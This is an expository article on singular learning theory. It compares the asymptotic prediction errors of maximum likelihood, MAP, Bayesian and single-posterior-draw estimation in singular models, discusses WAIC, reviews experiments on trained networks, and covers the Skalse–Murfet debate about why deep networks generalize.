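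If the prior density is continuous and positive everywhere on a bounded parameter set, MAP's coefficient cannot exceed ML's. Both equal half the average of Y² at the chosen direction, and ML chooses the direction where Y² is largest. A prior that favours directions with small scores can lower the MAP error, but MAP still does not account for the volume around the peak. In the cone model with a uniform prior, MAP is the same as ML. At c = 1 and d = 100, using the peak of the posterior gives a coefficient of 29.5, while averaging over the posterior gives 0.5.

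With Jeffreys' prior MAP does worse than ML, because the factor |r|^d pushes the estimate away from the apex. Maximizing the posterior density gives

√n·r = ½(Y + √(Y² + 4d))

for a positive score Y. At c = 1 and d = 100 the coefficient works out to about 106, compared with 50.5 for Bayes under the same prior.

That number also depends on the coordinates. If one describes the cone by r¹⁰¹ instead of r, the same prior becomes flat, and the MAP coefficient returns to 29.5. The Bayes prediction does not change, because probabilities of regions do not depend on coordinates. A prior with infinite density at the truth can even make MAP look perfect, but Amari and colleagues dismiss that choice as unfair.

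### When the ML error has no finite coefficient

Watanabe's theorem assumes a bounded parameter set. Without this assumption, the number of nearly independent scores can grow with n. The largest of k independent squared standard normal variables is about 2 log k, so the maximum then grows without bound.

In a mixture of two normal distributions, a second component with a tiny weight can be centered anywhere, and its scores at two distant positions are almost uncorrelated. Hartigan found about log n positions with nearly independent scores, so the likelihood ratio grows like log log n. For multilayer networks, Amari and colleagues report that Fukumizu derived in 2003 that it grows like log n under certain conditions.

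A simple construction gives this faster rate. Two tanh units with very steep weights can form a narrow bump that covers a single input and fits the noise there exactly. The largest squared noise value among the n inputs is about 2 log n. A bump placed there has a squared height of about 2 log n and covers about 1/n of the inputs, so it adds an error of order (log n)/n, which eventually exceeds any constant divided by n.

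In some models the ML estimate does not exist. Watanabe gives the example y = a·sin(bx) with unbounded parameters and a true output of zero. For typical inputs, a large enough a and a suitable high frequency b bring the curve arbitrarily close to every data point. Some other frequency always fits better, so the likelihood has no maximum.

In Bayesian prediction, the errors of the first n predictions add up to at most 1 − log V(1/n) on average, where V is the prior volume defined earlier. This bound follows from restricting the marginal likelihood to parameters with K(w) < 1/n. If V follows the usual law, the total grows no faster than about λ log n, even when the parameter set is unbounded. Errors of size (log n)/n at every n would add up to about ½(log n)², which exceeds this bound for large n.

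### No inequality covers every singular model

On average, a Gibbs draw never predicts better than Bayes. This is because logarithmic loss is convex, so the loss of an averaged prediction is never greater than the average loss of the separate predictions. With the ordinary posterior, Watanabe gives λ + ν for the Gibbs draw and λ for Bayes, and ν is never negative.

No such argument applies to ML. Murfet and colleagues write that its constant C is "generally greater" than λ, and Wei and Lau write that it can be much larger. Watanabe's theorems give a formula for each method's error but do not imply that λ is at most C. There are singular models where ML does better than Bayes, even with a uniform prior and the truth well inside the parameter region.

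One example is

y = (w₁² + … + w_k²)·x + noise,

with a true slope of zero. The slope cannot be negative. In half of all samples the noise favours a negative slope, and ML then returns exactly zero, the correct answer. Its coefficient is therefore 1/4 for every k. For Bayes, the loss is proportional to the fourth power of the length of w, so the good region has a radius proportional to ε^(1/4) and λ = k/4. The two methods tie at k = 1, and ML wins for every larger k. With ten weights the coefficients are 2.5 for Bayes and 0.25 for ML, although 2.5 is still only half the regular value of 5.

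The prior causes this result, as it did in the cone model with Jeffreys' prior. A uniform density over ten weights gives very little probability to slopes near zero, while the model can depart from the true function in only one direction, so ML has little noise to fit. Redundant hidden units usually create the opposite situation, in which many parameters give nearly the right function and small changes to them produce functions of many different shapes.

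## Truths near a singularity, and networks trained by gradient descent

In the tanh example, ML and Bayes have different error coefficients because the true output is exactly zero. If the true output is instead a₀·tanh(b₀x), with a₀ and b₀ both nonzero, the model is regular apart from the mirror-image parameter, and both methods eventually reach the error 1/n. The cross ab = 0 has no area in the parameter plane, so one could object that singular truths are too rare to matter.

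But "eventually" can mean tens of thousands of observations. With a₀ = b₀ = 0.1, predicting zero has an excess loss of only about a₀²b₀²/6, or 0.000017, so the true parameter's expected advantage in log likelihood over zero doesn't reach 1 until n is about 60,000. With far fewer observations, this truth is hard to distinguish from a singular one.

### Truths close to a singularity

Watanabe and Amari (2002), in *The Effect of Singularities in a Learning Machine*, studied such cases by moving the truth towards the singularity as n grows, so that it stays equally hard to detect. Their model is

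y = a·[b₁e₁(x) + … + b_N·e_N(x)] + noise,

where the noise has variance 1 and the functions eⱼ are uncorrelated with mean square 1. N is the number of weights from the inputs to the hidden unit. The true function has the same form, and its vector of coefficients has length s/√n. The standard error of each coefficient is 1/√n, so s is the distance from the singularity in standard errors.

Setting wⱼ = abⱼ turns the model into ordinary linear regression with N coefficients. Both versions contain the same functions, so ML gives the same prediction in both, with error N/(2n) whatever the value of s. Bayesian prediction differs because a smooth prior on a and b is not flat in w. If the prior on b depends only on ‖b‖, the density of w near zero is proportional to 1/‖w‖^(N−1), which pulls the estimate towards zero.

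At s = 0 the Bayes coefficient is 1/2 for every N, and as s grows it approaches the regular value N/2. In between, it can exceed the regular value:

| N | Distances s at which Bayes does worse than N/(2n) |
|---|---|
| 2 | above 2.8 |
| 3 | between 3.8 and 6.8 |
| 4 or more | none |

For large s the coefficient is approximately

N/2 − (N − 1)(N − 3)/(2s²).

The pull towards zero biases the estimate but also reduces the noise in all N coefficients. With two coefficients, the bias adds more error than the noise reduction removes once the truth is a few standard errors away. With ten coefficients and s = 10, Bayes is still slightly better, at 4.7 against 5. Watanabe and Amari computed the full curves only for N from 2 to 6, so for larger N they rely on this expansion.

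They also found that a model that predicts badly can have the lower free energy. For N = 2 and s = 3, the model y = 0 has error 4.5/n, while Bayes prediction with the full model has error of about 1/n. But for large enough n, y = 0 has the lower free energy, because the full model incurs a penalty of ½ log n and improves the fit by an amount that does not grow with n.

### How the posterior moves between regions

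The same trade-off between fit and volume decides where the posterior concentrates within a single model. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework*, divides the parameter space into regions. Region k has a lowest loss Lₖ and its own learning coefficient λₖ, which give it a local free energy

Fₖ ≈ nLₖ + λₖ log n.

The posterior probability of region k is proportional to exp(−Fₖ), so the region with the smallest Fₖ has nearly all the probability. At small sample sizes, this can be a simple region with a slightly worse fit. As the sample grows, the loss term grows faster than the logarithmic term, so a better-fitting region eventually has the smallest Fₖ.

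Suppose region A has λ = 1 and region B has λ = 5, and the lowest loss in A is 0.001 higher than in B. Their free energies are equal when 0.001n = 4 log n, near n = 43,000. At n = 20,000, A's free energy is lower by about 20, so the odds in favour of A are about e²⁰ to 1 (ignoring constant terms). At n = 60,000, B's free energy is lower by about 16.

Watanabe warns that the posterior may concentrate in a region that does not predict best. The error of Bayes prediction, measured from the lowest loss in B, is about 0.001 + 1/n within A and 5/n within B. B therefore predicts better above n = 4,000, but the posterior stays in A until n is about 43,000. At n = 20,000, the errors are 0.00105 in A and 0.00025 in B. The posterior moves late because the free energy adds up the errors of all past predictions, including B's large early ones, while generalization error measures only the next prediction.

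ML does not depend on volume, so its estimate moves to B at a much smaller n than the Bayesian posterior does. If B is a regular region with ten parameters, ML's coefficient there is also 5, and at n = 20,000 ML predicts about four times better than Bayes. The Bayesian advantage at a fixed singular truth holds for large n, but it can reverse at smaller n.

### One draw from the posterior

Deep networks raise a different difficulty. Developers usually train them to one set of weights by gradient descent, which does not average over a posterior and may stop before reaching the maximum likelihood. The closest that the theory comes to this is the tempered posterior, the version with the likelihood raised to a power β. By Watanabe's formula from the previous section, its averaged prediction has

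error ≈ [(λ − ν)/β + ν]/n.

For a single draw, the expansions in *An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models* give

error ≈ [λ/β + ν]/n.

At β = 1 these are λ/n for Bayes and (λ + ν)/n for the Gibbs draw. As β goes to infinity, both reduce to ν/n if ν, which can change with β, stays bounded. The link to maximum likelihood is only formal, because β is fixed in the theorem while n goes to infinity.

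Watanabe notes that in a regular model, λ and ν both equal d/2 at every β. A single posterior draw then has error d/n, twice that of maximum likelihood. A low λ alone therefore doesn't guarantee that a single draw predicts well.

Watanabe estimated λ and ν for a network with three inputs, three tanh hidden units and three outputs, when the true function needs only one hidden unit. The network has 18 parameters, so λ and ν would both be 9 if it were regular. The estimates, from 100 training sets of 200 observations each, were λ ≈ 5.6 and ν ≈ 7.9. The coefficient of 1/n in the expected generalization error is therefore about 5.6 for Bayesian prediction and 13.5 (λ + ν) for a single draw from the posterior. The latter is worse than the 9 for maximum likelihood in a regular model with the same number of parameters.

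A single posterior draw can still do far better than ML in a singular model. In the cone model with c = 1 and d = 100, its coefficient is about 2, compared with 0.5 for Bayes and 29.5 for ML. The draw's coefficient is half the sum of 1 and the posterior average of the squared noise score, which is about 3. ML instead uses the largest squared score, which is about 59. Even without averaging, a draw usually avoids the rare directions that fit the noise best, so it matters a great deal whether gradient descent behaves more like a posterior draw or more like ML.

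### Estimating the error without knowing the truth

One can estimate ν from the data. For each observation, compute the variance of its log likelihood across the posterior, and let V be the sum of these variances. At β = 1 the average of V tends to 2ν. The widely applicable information criterion (WAIC) is

WAIC = training loss of the Bayes prediction + V/n.

The average training loss, relative to that of the best distribution in the model, is (λ − 2ν)/n. Adding V/n gives λ/n, the Bayesian generalization error. The calculation doesn't require knowing the true distribution, λ or ν, and it works for both regular and singular models under the theory's usual assumptions.

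The 18-parameter network gives a test. The averages below leave out the true distribution's own loss:

| Quantity | Average |
|---|---|
| Actual Bayes generalization error | 0.0264 |
| WAIC | 0.0278 |
| Leave-one-out cross-validation | 0.0298 |
| Training error plus d/n, the AIC correction | 0.0389 |

Another common measure, the deviance information criterion, was −35 in its original form. It evaluates the model at the posterior mean of the parameters, which in a singular model can be far from every parameter that fits well.

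WAIC estimates the error accurately on average over training sets, but it is a poor guide to which training set gave the better prediction. Across the 100 sets, its correlation with the actual error was −0.87. Watanabe proves that the actual error and the cross-validation error add up to nearly 2λ/n on every large sample, so when one is unusually low, the other is unusually high.

WAIC is mainly used to compare models. *Neural Network*, a demonstration on Watanabe's website, uses it to rank five candidate networks by estimated loss, and the WAIC estimates are lower than AIC's. The quantity V/(2n) estimates how much worse a single posterior draw is than the full posterior average. Both WAIC and V/(2n) require samples from the posterior, which are hard to obtain for large networks, and neither measures the error of weights found by gradient descent.

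### Experiments on trained networks

Murfet and colleagues tested whether a small amount of Bayesian averaging improves a trained network. Their networks had three inputs and three outputs. A block with one or five hidden ReLU layers fed two final layers, each with a 3×3 weight matrix, with or without a ReLU between them. They generated the data from a network of the same design with random weights and added unit Gaussian noise.

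They first trained all the weights by gradient descent for 5,000 passes through the data. They call the result MAP, although they describe the training loss as plain mean squared error, which corresponds to ML. They then froze the early layers, sampled the weights of the last layer or the last two from their posterior, and averaged 1,000 predictions. The slope of the error against 1/n estimates the error coefficient:

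| Network | Trained weights only | Averaging over last layer | Averaging over last two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hidden layer, no final ReLU | 10.7 | 6.4 | 9.7 |
| 1 hidden layer, final ReLU | 5.3 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| 5 hidden layers, no final ReLU | 1.44 | 1.30 | 1.29 |
| 5 hidden layers, final ReLU | 1.98 | 1.47 | 0.84 |

Averaging helped in every case, by 9% to 58%. Sampling two layers is closer to full Bayes, but in the first network it did worse than sampling only one. Murfet and colleagues suggest that the sampler may work poorly on the singular posterior over two layers.

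Training by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on batches of 32 observations gave worse weights, and averaging helped more. For the network with one hidden layer and a final ReLU, the slope was 35.6 for the trained weights and 10.7 after averaging over the last layer. When the true function lay outside the model, averaging again helped, but for the five-layer networks a straight line explained less than 30% of the variation in error. The published results for that case are also identical for full-batch and small-batch training, so they can't be counted as two separate tests.

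These experiments support averaging, but they do not show that trained networks have the large errors that maximum likelihood can produce at a singularity. The five-layer networks have at least 148 weights, so a regular model of that size would have a coefficient of at least 74, but gradient descent on the full data had a slope below 2. The experiments also do not show whether training reached the maximum likelihood.

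Murfet and colleagues found slopes above 1,000 with a normal approximation to the posterior, even when it covered only the last layer. They take this poor performance as confirmation that such approximations fail in singular models. But with the earlier layers frozen, the output is linear in the last layer's weights, and with the normal prior they used, the posterior is exactly normal. The failure in the last-layer case probably has a numerical cause.

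They also estimated λ at about 0.56 for a 21-parameter network of five ReLU units, when the true function uses all five. They note that λ would be 8 if the loss were quadratic in the directions leading away from the set of true parameters, and conclude that it is not. However, the five units switch on along five different lines, so the loss curves in 16 independent directions and λ should be 8. The low estimate more likely comes from the limited sample or the sampler.

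Murfet and colleagues list whether SGD resembles posterior sampling as an open question. They cite several works, including Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), suggesting that the noise from small batches keeps the weights moving so that, in the long run, they are distributed according to the posterior. If so, the error of the final weights would be (λ + ν)/n rather than λ/n.

### The dispute over deep learning

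Joar Skalse argues in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) that the theory does not explain why neural networks generalize. A network with 500,000 weights trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits predicts new images well. One would not expect this of a polynomial of degree 500,000 fitted to 50,000 points, yet a polynomial model can also be singular if its coefficients are products of parameters. Skalse illustrates this with

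f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅x⁴

and claims that x⁴ has a lower λ than simpler solutions, so that the posterior would favour the more complex function.

The general point is right, but this example does not follow from the rules for λ. If the data determine all five coefficients, each contributes 1/2 whether or not it is zero, so λ is 5/2 for every true polynomial. Only the multiplicity differs, and it slightly favours the constant function, for which it is 11, over x⁴, for which it is 7. A simpler model that does illustrate the point is y = (1 + w³)x² + noise, where λ is 1/2 if the true function is zero and only 1/6 if it is x².

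In the comments on Skalse's post, Daniel Murfet replied that λ measures how hard it is to refine a parameter within a given model, not how simple a function is in the abstract. Murfet also distinguished the question of how a model with far more parameters than seem necessary can generalize at all from the question of why neural networks in particular do well on natural data. Murfet thinks the theory comes close to answering the first, subject to doubts about the large-sample limit, the technical conditions and the difference between Bayesian learning and SGD. Murfet agreed that the theory does not answer the second, though it reduces the question to why the lowest loss, λ and ν are small for such networks and data. Skalse agreed that this stated the criticism accurately.

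Another commenter's partial answer was that when a small network generates the data, a larger network learns them more easily because its redundant units give it a lower λ. This agrees with the known values of λ for tanh networks. But as Skalse pointed out, the argument assumes that real data resemble the output of small networks.

Skalse also objects that the results rely on unlimited data, where classical learning theory already guarantees good predictions for any model of limited capacity. That guarantee does not give the constant in λ/n or distinguish Bayesian prediction from maximum likelihood, but the puzzle does concern limited data. Murfet considers it an empirical question how accurate the formulas are at realistic sample sizes, and reports that the free energy formula has worked surprisingly well at fairly small n in small models.

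*SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* extends the same objection. At finite n, the approximation error may grow exponentially with something like the number of parameters, and the exact law holds only if the singularity remains exact however much data there is. The near-singular truths above illustrate the second problem.

Skalse also doubts that the most singular points dominate the posterior in practice, because that result requires both an analytic loss and unlimited data. For the loss a²b² on the unit square, this dominance develops slowly. At ε = 0.000001, which corresponds to a million observations, only 42% of the volume with loss below ε lies within 0.1 of the origin, the most singular point, in both coordinates.

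Skalse proposes instead that far more weight settings produce simple functions than complex ones, and that SGD acts roughly like random sampling among the settings that fit the data. *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam* replies that this too is a study of singular models and could be linked to λ and ν.

Skalse's explanation relies on SGD being similar to Bayesian sampling, so the criticism does not concern the use of gradient descent. Murfet thinks the difference between the two is probably larger than Skalse believes. Another commenter considers this difference essential for explaining why networks trained on modular addition sometimes memorize the examples even though they can learn the general rule.
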